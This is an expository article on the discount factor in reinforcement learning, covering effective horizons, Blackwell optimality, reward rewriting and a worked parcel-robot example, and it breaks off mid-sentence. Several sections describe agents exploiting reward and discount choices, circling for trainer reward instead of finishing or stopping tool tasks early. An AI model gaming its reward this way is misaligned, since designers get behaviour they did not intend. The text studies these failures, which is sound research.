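# The discount factor as part of the task in reinforcement learning, and whether several discount factors specify goals more robustly

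## Rewards, returns and what a discount factor does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program is called the agent, whatever it acts on is called the environment, and the reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A designer who wants a certain behaviour has to choose rewards that lead to it, and most advice on specifying behaviour is about this choice. But the designer, or whoever writes the learning algorithm, also has to pick a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. It determines how a small reward soon compares with a large reward later, so two agents with identical rewards and different discount factors can learn opposite behaviour.

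### The model of a task

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For a delivery robot, a state might record the robot's position, its battery charge and the parcels on board, and the reward might be 1 for each delivery. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to record anything from the past that still matters.

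A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is what the agent learns. An agent that follows a policy from time t onwards receives a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Since transitions can be random, the agent maximises its expected return. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state, V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

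### How far ahead the agent looks

A reward of 1 that arrives after k steps contributes γᵏ to the return. Common settings of γ look close together, but the powers soon drive them apart:

| γ | Worth of a reward of 1 after 10 steps | After 100 steps | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1,000 steps |

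To derive the last column, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so that G = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying by γ gives the same series without its first term, so G − γG = 1 and G = 1/(1 − γ). The endless discounted stream is worth as much as an undiscounted stream that stops after 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is why people call this number the effective horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) note in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that tree-search planners usually set their search depth to 1/(1 − γ).

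The effective horizon is only a rough measure. Steps beyond it still hold a little over a third of the total weight, and at γ = 0.99, where the horizon is 100 steps, it takes 459 steps to cover 99% of the weight. A large enough reward far beyond the horizon can still determine what the agent does.

### What the number can stand for

One interpretation of γ, used by economists, is a preference for earlier rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this idea to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived discounting by a constant factor from the conditions that a person prefers earlier rewards to equal later ones and that this preference depends on relative delays, not calendar dates. A constant factor also gives time consistency, so the plan that ranks best now still ranks best when its later steps arrive. If the rewards are money, γ corresponds to an interest rate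 of (1 − γ)/γ per step, or about 1% at γ = 0.99.

γ can also be read as the probability that the task continues after each step. Suppose the task ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, whatever the agent does, because somebody switches the robot off or its motor fails. The chance that the task is still running after k steps is then γᵏ. If the agent adds up the rewards it receives before the task ends, each reward counts towards the expected total in proportion to the chance of receiving it, so the expected total equals the discounted return. The task lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, criticize this reading because a constant γ implies the same risk everywhere. A real robot is more likely to break on the stairs than in the corridor, and a discount factor that varies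 with the state can represent that difference.

Discounting also has a purely technical use. Without it, an endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, and infinite totals cannot be compared. With γ below 1 and no reward larger than r, the return cannot exceed r/(1 − γ). Discounting also makes learning converge. Many algorithms keep an estimate of each state's value and repeatedly replace it with the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. In the exact version of this procedure, each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are guaranteed to cut the error to a hundredth of its original size. The same guarantee takes 4,603 rounds at γ = 0.999 and does not hold for any number of rounds at γ = 1.

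There are technical reasons to keep γ low, but a higher γ gives the agent more foresight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), in which agents learned to adjust the settings of an optimisation program while it ran, reports that larger discount factors eased planning over long horizons but made learning less stable. Part of the difficulty is the size of the values. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states, with a reward of 3 on one transition and 0 on the other two. The value of the best-placed state rises from 6.15 at γ = 0.8 to 101.01 at γ = 0.99, yet its lead over the worst-placed state stays close to 2. An agent needs that difference to choose between actions, and at high γ it must learn a difference of 2 between values of around 100. The paper's remedy is to subtract the average reward before learning,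 which makes discount factors near 1 much easier to use. This weakens the technical case for a low γ, at least in tasks where the method applies.

### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

The need for discounting depends on the kind of task. An episodic task, such as a game or a single delivery, ends and starts again. The sum of rewards in each episode is usually finite even at γ = 1, so a designer can do without discounting. If the episode has a fixed length, the best action may depend on the time left as well as the state, in which case the best policy is not stationary. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball player for whom a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

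Continuing tasks have no natural end. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, list the routing of internet packets, the management of a warehouse's stock and the cooling of a data centre. Here the undiscounted sum usually diverges, and the main alternative to discounting is to maximise the average reward per step,

r(π) = lim (1/n) E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ] as n grows without bound.

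The average-reward criterion gives the reward at step one million the same weight as the reward at step one. However, events that happen only finitely often do not affect the average, so a serious accident in the first hour makes no difference if the long-run rate afterwards is the same. Dewanto and Gallagher show the extreme case, in which one models an episodic task as ending in a state that gives zero reward for ever. Every policy then has an average reward of zero, so the criterion cannot be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

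As γ approaches 1, the discounted value multiplied by (1 − γ) approaches the average reward. In any finite MDP there is also a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policies stay the same. This threshold differs from task to task and is hard to compute even when the whole MDP is known.

### Two discount factors under one letter

Using γ for two different numbers causes much confusion. The evaluation discount defines what the designer wants, and the learning discount is the one the algorithm uses while it trains or plans. Jiang and colleagues separated the two and asked which learning discount gives the best results when they are measured with the evaluation discount.

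If an agent has a perfect model of its environment and unlimited computing time, its learning discount, the one it plans with, should equal the evaluation discount, the one used to judge its performance. When the model is estimated from limited data, a smaller learning discount can do better. One explanation is that γ controls how many policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward qualifies, and the number grows as γ rises. The more policies there are, the greater the risk that the planner picks one because it suits the errors in the data. In experiments on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99, the best learning discount was often lower than 0.99 and tended to rise as the planner got more data.

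Researchers seldom state both the discount factor used for training and the one used for evaluation. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, observes that researchers train agents for Atari video games, a standard test, on discounted reward but score them on the undiscounted total. He recommends that papers report the two discounts separately, because otherwise it is unclear which of two policies, each optimal for its own γ, is better.

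Some researchers set the learning discount by a formula. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on speeding up learning with earlier data, sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the episode length and keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995. For an episode of 1,000 steps this gives γ = 0.995, so a reward on the last step counts for less than 1% of its full value at the first step. That may be sensible for the paper's tasks, but the formula depends only on the episode length and doesn't account for what people want from the robot.

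### Problem or algorithm

Researchers disagree about whether γ belongs to the task or to the method of solving it, and even their definitions of an MDP differ. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, include γ in the definition and mention the pair of reward and discount as one common account of what a task is. Castro leaves γ out of the definition. Naik and colleagues (2024) call it a parameter of the algorithm, not part of the problem. Dewanto and Gallagher consider discounting inherent in the task when the environment has a real interest rate or a real risk of breakdown, and artificial otherwise.

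Naik and colleagues (2019) give the most developed argument for keeping γ out of the problem. It concerns continuing tasks with too many states for a table. With a table, there is always one policy that is best in every state. A neural network of limited size cannot represent every policy, and among those it can represent, one may do better in some states and worse in others, so comparing them overall requires weighting the states. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them seems natural, and it makes the weighted average of discounted values equal to the average reward divided by (1 − γ), so the ranking of policies is the same for every γ. If only the starting state is weighted, γ can still affect the ranking, but they argue that this gives undue importance to the early part of a task that never ends.

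I̶t is a good argument against careless discounting.

Whether it takes γ out of the goal is less clear. If a designer does care less about what happens later, weight on the early part is what the designer asked for. The same paper also shows that the choice of γ matters in common algorithms. In its example, an agent chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a reward of 2 after five steps. Algorithms that pick the action with the higher discounted value go left when γ is small and right when γ is large, so γ "actually changes the problem being solved."

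### The reward hypothesis

The dispute bears on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which many researchers take as the foundation of the field. The hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. It does not specify whether or how to discount that sum.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true for the hypothesis to hold. They start from a designer's preferences between histories, that is, between whole sequences of events, including gambles over them. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of rational choice by von Neumann and Morgenstern: the preferences are complete and transitive, mixing both options with the same third one does not reverse them, and there is always a break-even gamble between a better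 and a worse outcome. The fifth is new and concerns delay. Take two futures and put the same extra step t in front of both. The axiom requires the gap in desirability between them to shrink by a factor γ(t), which may depend on the step but not on the two futures. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a utility u exists with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where h is the rest of the history. This is the return again, written one step at a time, with a reward that depends only on the latest step (a Markovian reward).

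In this result, the designer's preferences determine γ as well as the reward. Suppose a designer is indifferent between one parcel delivered now and two parcels delivered ten steps from now, and values nothing else. With a constant discount, 1 = 2γ¹⁰, so γ is about 0.933. An engineer who sets γ to 0.99 because it is the default gives the agent a different goal from the designer's. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to hide γ from the agent by sending rewards that are already discounted, but this only moves the discount into the reward. Their result also covers other standard settings, since γ = 1 gives total or average reward and a γ that drops to zero at the end of each episode gives episodic tasks.

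Some goals fail the test. For example, "maximise deliveries, provided that the expected energy use stays under a limit" can violate the axioms on mixing and on break-even gambles. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore urges designers to learn what they give up when they write a goal as a reward. For goals that pass, the evaluation discount is part of the task and the learning discount is part of the algorithm. The learning discount shapes what the agent does, so if a designer never states an evaluation discount, the learning discount in effect takes its place.

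For an agent with a perfect model and rewards between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues show that the loss from planning with the wrong γ, measured by the evaluation discount, is at most the difference between the effective horizons of the two discounts. Planning with 0.9 when the designer means 0.99 can thus reduce the return by up to 100 − 10 = 90, out of a highest possible return of 100. This bound rules out very little, and the actual loss in a given task may be zero. The best choice can also change more than once as γ rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple fork at which the agent goes left for very small and very large γ and right for values in between. If reward and discount factor together define the task, it matters how wide a range of γ leads the agent to do what the designer intended, and whether giving the agent several discount factors can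 reduce the harm from a wrong value.

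## How the best behaviour changes with the discount factor

Suppose a delivery robot has one choice to make, at step 0. It can fetch a small parcel, which brings a reward of 1 at step 2. It can fetch a large parcel, which brings a reward of 2 at step 12, and this is what its designer wants. Or it can stay on its charging dock, where it receives 0.02 at every step from step 0 onwards, for ever, perhaps because someone added a little reward for a full battery. Nothing follows a delivery. The returns are

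small parcel: γ²

large parcel: 2γ¹²

idling: 0.02(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.02/(1 − γ)

| γ | Small parcel | Large parcel | Idling | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | idle |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.04 | small parcel |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.20 | small parcel |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.40 | large parcel |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.77 | 2.00 | idle |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 20.00 | idle |

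The best choice can change only where two options have equal returns. The two parcels tie when γ² = 2γ¹², so γ¹⁰ = 1/2 and γ is about 0.933. Idling ties with the small parcel when γ²(1 − γ) = 0.02, which has two solutions between 0 and 1, about 0.154 and 0.979. Idling ties with the large parcel when γ¹²(1 − γ) = 0.01, at about 0.770 and 0.9885. The ties at 0.770 and 0.979 don't affect the best choice, because the third option has a higher return at both points. The robot should therefore idle when γ is below about 0.154, fetch the small parcel up to about 0.933, fetch the large parcel up to about 0.9885, and idle again above that.

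We call the range of γ over which the intended policy is optimal that policy's discount window. Here it runs from 0.933 to 0.9885, which corresponds to effective horizons of 15 to 87 steps. The common settings 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 all fall outside this window. At γ = 0.99, idling has the highest return, so a robot that idles has not malfunctioned.

The window also depends on the rewards. Halving the idle reward to 0.01 moves the upper edge to about 0.995, and raising it to 0.05 lowers the edge to 0.958. Above roughly 0.058, the large parcel is never the best choice. Setting the idle reward to zero removes the upper edge, so the idle reward could be seen as the real mistake. But with any positive idle reward, idling becomes the best choice once γ is close enough to 1, because its value (0.02/(1 − γ) for a reward of 0.02) grows without limit while the large parcel is never worth more than 2.

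### Why the switches are finite in number

Larger tasks have the same structure. Fix a policy in a finite MDP, let r list its expected reward in each state, and let P be the table of its transition probabilities. Its values satisfy v = r + γPv, so

v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. Solving this system of linear equations gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The gap between two policies' values in a state is then also a ratio of polynomials, and it equals zero at only finitely many γ unless it is zero everywhere. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, and some policy of this kind is always optimal. The best policy can therefore change at only finitely many values of γ.

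Smallwood proved a sharper result in 1966, which *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi) uses to infer an agent's discount factor from its policy. The range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with a constant optimal policy, and the policies on neighbouring intervals differ in only one state. Where two intervals meet, both policies have the same value in every state. The optimal return is therefore continuous in γ, although its slope can change abruptly where the policy changes. At γ = 0.9885, the parcel robot's return is about 1.74 whether it fetches the large parcel or idles. Just above that point the robot idles, and its return rises with γ about seven times as fast as it did just below.

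When the reward streams are fixed in advance, Descartes' rule of signs limits how often the preference between two options can switch as the discount factor changes. The number of discount factors between 0 and 1 at which the options tie is at most the number of times the difference between their reward streams changes sign over time. The small parcel's stream minus the large one's is positive at step 2 and negative at step 12, so there is at most one tie. The small parcel's stream minus that of idling is negative at steps 0 and 1, positive at step 2 and negative from then on, so there are at most two.

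This is how one policy can be optimal on separate intervals, as idling is for the parcel robot. There is no general limit to how often this can happen. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) shows that for any even number of switching points, placed anywhere between 0 and 1, some MDP with only two policies has exactly those switches. In the construction, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the task. The other leads through a chain of states whose rewards are the coefficients of a polynomial in γ, chosen so that the polynomial crosses 1 at the desired points. The construction is artificial, but it shows that a policy that is optimal at two discount factors may not be optimal at the values in between. The parcel robot, for example, idles at 0.1 and at 0.99 but not at every value between them.

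If the whole MDP is known, a designer can compute every interval of γ on which a policy is optimal. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues compare the policy with each of the N(|A| − 1) policies that differ from it in one state, where N is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For each comparison, they solve a polynomial equation to find the values of γ at which the two policies tie. They keep the ties at which the original policy is optimal, then test a point between each neighbouring pair to see whether the policy is optimal there too. The method needs the exact transition probabilities and rewards, which a reinforcement learning agent usually has to discover by acting.

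### The Blackwell discount factor

The last interval ends at γ = 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ < 1 that is close enough to 1. Every finite MDP has such a policy, and it also has the highest possible average reward. The Blackwell discount factor is the smallest threshold above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones.

Grand-Clément and Petrik distinguish the Blackwell discount factor from a threshold that earlier authors often used in its place, the point from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, an agent chooses between a sure 1 and two delayed streams worth 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The sure 1 is optimal up to γ = 1/4 and from γ = 1/2 onwards, but the first stream is worth more in between. At exactly γ = 3/4, the second stream is also worth 1, so an agent planning with that discount factor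 may pick it, although it is worth less than 1 at every higher γ. The older threshold is therefore 1/2, while the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

For the parcel robot, the Blackwell discount factor is about 0.9885, and the Blackwell-optimal policy is to idle. Idling earns an average of 0.02 per step, whereas a single delivery followed by nothing averages zero. People often recommend a γ close to 1 when a task has no natural discount factor, but here that advice leads to the unintended behaviour. Above the Blackwell discount factor, the optimal policy stops changing as γ rises, but it need not be the policy the designer wants.

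Even where the Blackwell-optimal policy is the intended one, finding the threshold is difficult. In *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper marked as work in progress, Denis (2019) considers an agent that can stay where it is for a tiny reward ε per step or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step for ever. Staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1 − γ), so staying is better whenever ε > γᴴ. With ε = 0.01, the agent needs a γ above 0.955 to prefer walking if the better place is 100 steps away, and above 0.995 if it is 1,000 steps away. A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can compute a safe γ, but if any one of these is unknown, every γ leads to the wrong policy in some task that fits the known facts. An agent that has never visited the better place knows neither its distance nor its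 reward.

Denis also ran delayed Q-learning just above the threshold. This algorithm has a proven limit on how much experience it needs to get close to the optimal value. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold, the agent ended up collecting the small reward in all five runs, each of about 26 billion samples. With γ a little higher, at 0.85, it found the better policy in all five. The successful runs also used a looser error tolerance, 0.1 instead of 0.05, but that should if anything have made the task harder. Close to a switching point, the two policies are worth almost the same, so an algorithm that is only approximately right can end up with either. The usable part of a window is therefore narrower than the whole window. For the parcel robot, the large parcel beats both alternatives by at least 10% only when γ is between about 0.942 and 0.987.

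Grand-Clément and Petrik give a general upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor, 1 − η, where η depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision with which the probabilities and rewards are written down. They treat each discount factor at which two policies tie as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, then apply a theorem that limits how close two roots of such a polynomial can be. The bound holds however the states connect, but it is extremely loose. For the parcel task written out with 17 states, the formula gives an η of about 10⁻²³⁸⁹, whereas the true threshold is more than 0.01 below 1. In principle, a planner can use the bound to compute Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time by linear programming, but no learning algorithm could use a γ so close to 1.

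Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, with a range of discount factors on a small navigation grid where the threshold was about 0.83. Below the threshold the agent settled on worse policies, and above it learning slowed as γ rose, so the best results came from values near the threshold. In three families of tasks, the threshold changed with the number of states and with a constant in the reward function, but followed no simple rule, so a designer who tunes γ on a small version of a task cannot assume that the value will suit the full one.

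They also plotted the return as a function of two policy parameters in three environments. When γ was well below the threshold, the parameters that maximised the discounted return differed from those that maximised the average reward. The policy with the highest average reward could still be a local maximum of the discounted return, so an algorithm that gradually increases the discounted return might stop at the policy the designer wants only because it failed to find the global maximum.

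### When the score has a deadline

Researchers usually judge a trained agent by its total reward over a limited number of steps, even when they train it to maximise the discounted return. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) calls the resulting loss the metric gap. It is the best possible score on the designer's criterion minus the score of the policy that is optimal for the discounted return. It does not include losses from errors in learning.

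They worked out the gap for several grid tasks in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, scored by the undiscounted total over 12 steps. In one task the agent has to accept a small penalty on the way to a large reward, and a high γ gives a smaller gap than a low one. In another, an agent with a high γ goes to a large object first and a small one second, and runs out of steps before it has both. With a low γ it goes to the nearer, smaller object first and collects everything in time. In a third task, a wind pushes the agent to the left 40% of the time, whatever it does, so it has to choose between a risky short route and a safer detour. An intermediate γ does best there, but some gap remains for every γ because the best action depends on the time left, which the agent's policy does not take into account.

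The parcel robot example gives a similar result if the designer scores the undiscounted total over the first 50 steps. The large parcel scores 2, and the small parcel and idling each score 1. An agent trained on the endless discounted return therefore has a metric gap of 1 at γ = 0.9, 0 at γ = 0.95 and 1 at γ = 0.99.

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, define a critical discount as the smallest γ at which the policy that maximises the discounted return also maximises the total undiscounted reward of an episode. In their smallest example, going left gives a reward of 0.5 twice, and going right gives 0 and then 2. The discounted return is 0.5(1 + γ) for left and 2γ for right, so the critical discount is 1/3. In their grid example, each step gives a reward of −1, or −0.5 in a puddle. Below a critical discount of about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and ends with a total of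 −11, while an agent that walks to the goal gets −6.5.

On this account a high enough γ is always safe in theory, which seems to conflict with the task in which a high γ made the agent miss its deadline. The results differ because the agents maximise different returns. Tessler and Mannor's discounted return stops when the episode stops, and their policy can depend on the time left. Van Seijen and colleagues have the agent maximise an endless return without taking the time left into account. If the parcel robot's return also stopped after 50 steps, idling could never be worth more than 1, and the large parcel would be the best choice for every γ from 0.933 up to 1. Telling the agent about the deadline therefore makes the range of suitable γ much wider.

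In practice, γ can also be too high. Tessler and Mannor trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with γ between 0.9 and 1 and scored them on undiscounted reward. Performance peaked near 0.99. They attribute the decline at lower values to short-sightedness, which reflects a change in the best policy, and the decline at higher values to unstable learning, which does not.

A low γ can also fail when the best policy is the same for every γ. Van Seijen and colleagues built a chain of 50 states with a reward at each end, in which always going left is optimal whatever the discount factor. An agent that stored a separate value for every state learned this policy at all discount factors. When groups of neighbouring states shared features, performance collapsed below some γ, and this threshold was higher for wider groups. The researchers argue that a low γ makes the difference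 in value between the best and second-best action vary greatly across states. At γ = 0.5, a reward 50 steps away is worth about 10⁻¹⁵ of its full value, while the same reward one step away is worth half. An approximation shared across states has trouble representing both. The small size of the differences does not seem to be the problem, since multiplying all rewards by 100 did not help and raising all values by 100 did not hurt. Learning the logarithm of the values instead made lower discount factors workable.

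### Rewriting the reward for another discount factor

If γ and the reward together determine the best behaviour, a designer might hope to correct an unsuitable γ by changing the reward. In principle this always works. Let γ₁ be the discount factor the designer means, γ₂ the one the agent will use, and V\* the optimal values under the original reward R and γ₁. Define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a) + (γ₁ − γ₂) V\*(s′).

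An agent that uses R′ and γ₂ judges an action by the expected value of R′ plus γ₂ times the value of the next state. If we insert V\* for that value, the terms in γ₂ cancel:

R + (γ₁ − γ₂)V\*(s′) + γ₂V\*(s′) = R + γ₁V\*(s′).

Every action gets the same score as in the original task. V\* therefore also solves the new task. It is the only solution for any γ₂ below 1, so the two tasks have the same optimal policies.

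Suppose the parcel robot's task has γ₁ = 0.95, so it should fetch the large parcel, but the agent uses γ₂ = 0.99. The value of idling at γ₁ is 0.4, so the rewritten idle reward is 0.02 − 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.004 per step. Discounted at 0.99, these rewards again add up to 0.4, and fetching the large parcel is still best. The formula also works for an agent with γ₂ = 0, which considers only the next reward. Its rewritten rewards for the first action are 1.08 for setting out towards the large parcel, 0.90 for the small one and 0.40 for idling. These match the values in the table for γ = 0.95.

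To write R′, the designer must first solve the task with the right discount factor to get V\*. Anyone who has V\* and knows where each action leads can already work out the best action. The rewritten reward also depends on the transition probabilities at the time the designer computed it. Suppose somebody blocks a corridor and the large parcel now takes 30 steps. Under the original reward with the right discount factor, γ₁ = 0.95, the large parcel is then worth only 0.43 and the robot should fetch the small one. But the old R′ still gives the short-sighted agent 1.08 for setting out towards the large parcel.

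Tessler and Mannor prove a similar result for episodes of fixed length, where the replacement reward generally has to depend on the time step. They also show that for any γ above 0, some replacement preserves the ranking of whole trajectories as well as the best policy. Dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ is one such replacement, because it cancels the discount exactly. But it can make rewards very large. At γ = 0.9, it multiplies a reward at step 100 by more than 37,000. The result fails at γ = 0 because the division is impossible.

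The practical method learns the replacement reward instead of computing it. As the agent acts, the program ranks stretches of experience by their undiscounted totals and adjusts the new reward until its discounted sums give the same ranking. On Hopper this improved performance at discount factors up to 0.99 but did not remove the instability above that. The designer no longer has to solve the task in advance, but the program still needs the true criterion to rank the experience. The method therefore helps when the learning discount is poor but cannot make up for a missing evaluation discount.

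### When no policy is best everywhere

The intervals, the windows and the rewriting formula all assume that some policy is at least as good as every other in every state. Naik and colleagues (2019) argue that this assumption fails in continuing tasks when the agent cannot represent every policy. Suppose a robot's network cannot tell two corridors apart, so the robot must turn the same way in both. A left turn earns a reward only in the first corridor, and a right turn only in the second. "Always left" then has the higher value in the first corridor and "always right" in the second. Neither policy is best in both corridors at any γ, so the intervals are undefined until somebody decides how much weight each state gets.

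A designer can weight states by how often the agent visits them or by where it starts. Naik and colleagues allow that the designer could also choose other fixed weights, but this gives the agent information it would not otherwise receive, and they regard it as an extension of the usual problem.

They also argue that letting γ approach 1 does not help. Taking the limit of the scaled return before maximising gives the average reward, which is hard to optimise in that form. Algorithms instead maximise first, finding the best policy for each of a series of rising discount factors. They reach a Blackwell-optimal policy only after γ passes a threshold that depends on how long actions take to have consequences, and by then learning may have become unstable. The authors therefore recommend maximising the average reward directly.

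Using the average reward avoids the choice of γ, but it does not recover the behaviour the designer intended. In the original parcel task, idling is optimal under this criterion. That task is an unfair test because the robot chooses only once. If the robot instead returns to the start one step after each delivery and chooses again, small parcels earn 1 every 3 steps and large parcels earn 2 every 13 steps, so small parcels give the higher average reward. They also give the higher discounted return for every γ between 0 and 1, since γ²/(1 − γ³) is always larger than 2γ¹²/(1 − γ¹³) in that range. The rewards are the same as before, but no value of γ now makes large parcels the best choice, so a designer who wants them has to change the reward.

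## How a single discount factor leads to unintended behaviour

At γ = 0.99 the parcel robot idles because the tiny reward for sitting on the dock adds up to more than the reward for a delivery. Researchers have found the same effect in trained agents. They have also found the opposite failure, in which a lower γ makes an agent stop too early on tasks that need time. The agents in these cases often achieve a high return by the measure they were given. The problem comes from the combination of reward and discount factor, so a designer can change either, though each change has a drawback.

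### Circling instead of finishing

Some of the clearest evidence comes from agents that people train by hand. A person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it (+1) and another to punish it (−1). A program learns to predict these key presses from the state and action, and the agent uses the predictions as its reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, a study from the early 2010s, Knox and Stone asked which discount factor γ produces the behaviour the trainer wants.

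Trainers tend to reward more than they punish. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone later reviewed the records of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and 45 had given more reward than punishment in total. Eight of the Tetris trainers did so even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

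This habit does harm when reaching the goal ends the task. Suppose the agent can walk in a circle on which the trainer's rewards average c per step, with c above zero, while reaching the goal brings a single reward B and ends the episode. Circling for ever is worth c/(1 − γ). An agent next to the goal should therefore finish only if B is larger than that, which means

γ < 1 − c/B.

With B = 10 and c = 0.5, finishing is best up to γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.99 circling is worth 50, and at γ = 1 no finite reward for finishing can match it. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. To avoid it at γ = 1, a trainer would have to ensure that no loop in the task earns more reward than punishment, and they think few people would do this naturally.

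In their first experiment, Knox and Stone trained a new agent on each of 19 models of human reward from the car task, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. All 19 models led to the worst possible score at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and all five were going round in loops.

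The 19 trainers had originally taught agents that maximised only the next reward, so their way of rewarding may have suited a low γ. The second experiment therefore used the same γ during teaching as in testing. Forty-two people recruited online each taught an agent to cross a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose through 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. With only seven to ten people per group, the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not statistically significant, but 0 did differ significantly from 0.9 and from 1. Trainers punished far-sighted agents more, so people adapt to some extent, but 35 of the 42 reward models still contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

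Knox and Stone suggest setting γ to 0 for tasks of this kind. The agent then takes whichever action the trainer would reward most at that moment. However, the rewards can then describe only how to act, not what to achieve. If somebody blocks the usual route, an agent with γ = 0 has no incentive to look for another, whereas an agent with a high γ and a reward for arriving can plan a detour.

A designer who writes the reward in advance can instead keep γ = 1 and give −1 for every step until the goal, so that every loop loses reward. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give this as the right reward when the aim is to arrive as quickly as possible. This reward needs care if an episode can also end in a crash, because an early crash stops the penalties too. Knox and Stone could not use it with their trainers because they wanted a method that would also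 work in tasks without a goal.

### Finishing too soon

Lowering γ gives the agent less reason to circle, but it also encourages the agent to hurry. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report this problem in language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In one example, a user asks the model to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. In each turn, the model issues a command and reads the result. At the end, automatic checks decide whether the task is complete, and the model receives an outcome reward R of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. *ProCredit* also runs the checks after every turn and gives the turn a reward of 0.5 times the change in the fraction of checks passed.

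The method credits each turn with the discounted rewards from that turn onwards. Take a turn t, and split its credit at some later turn p into a part A, from the rewards up to and including p, and a part D, from everything after p, including R. Now insert one extra turn after p that changes nothing in the environment, such as reading a list again. The rewards in A arrive when they did before. Each reward in D arrives one turn later and picks up one more factor γ, so

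credit before = A + D

credit after = A + γD

loss = (1 − γ)D.

At γ = 0.95, inserting one turn reduces the value of all later reward by 5%, and inserting ten turns reduces it by 40%. At γ = 1, inserted turns do not reduce it. Ma and colleagues call this reduction a length tax. It depends only on the number of turns, so an agent is penalised as much for usefully checking its work as for needlessly repeating itself.

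A useful turn can make up for the extra discounting by making success more likely. Suppose an agent maximises only the discounted outcome reward, and would succeed with probability p if it stopped now and q if it spent one more turn checking. Checking is then worthwhile only if γq > p. At γ = 0.95, an agent with a 90% chance of success should check only if this raises its chance above 94.7%. Five turns of checking would have to raise a 70% chance to more than 90%. A user who just wants the task done would accept much smaller gains.

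Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps, with γ = 0.95 and with γ = 1. On the standard test set, the share of tasks completed rose from 68.5% to 71.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model when they removed discounting, from 68.2% to 78.2% for the 9-billion model and from 65.1% to 78.7% for the 35-billion model. They also sorted the test tasks by difficulty, using the success rates of GRPO, a standard method that gives every turn of an attempt the same credit. For the two smaller models they report:

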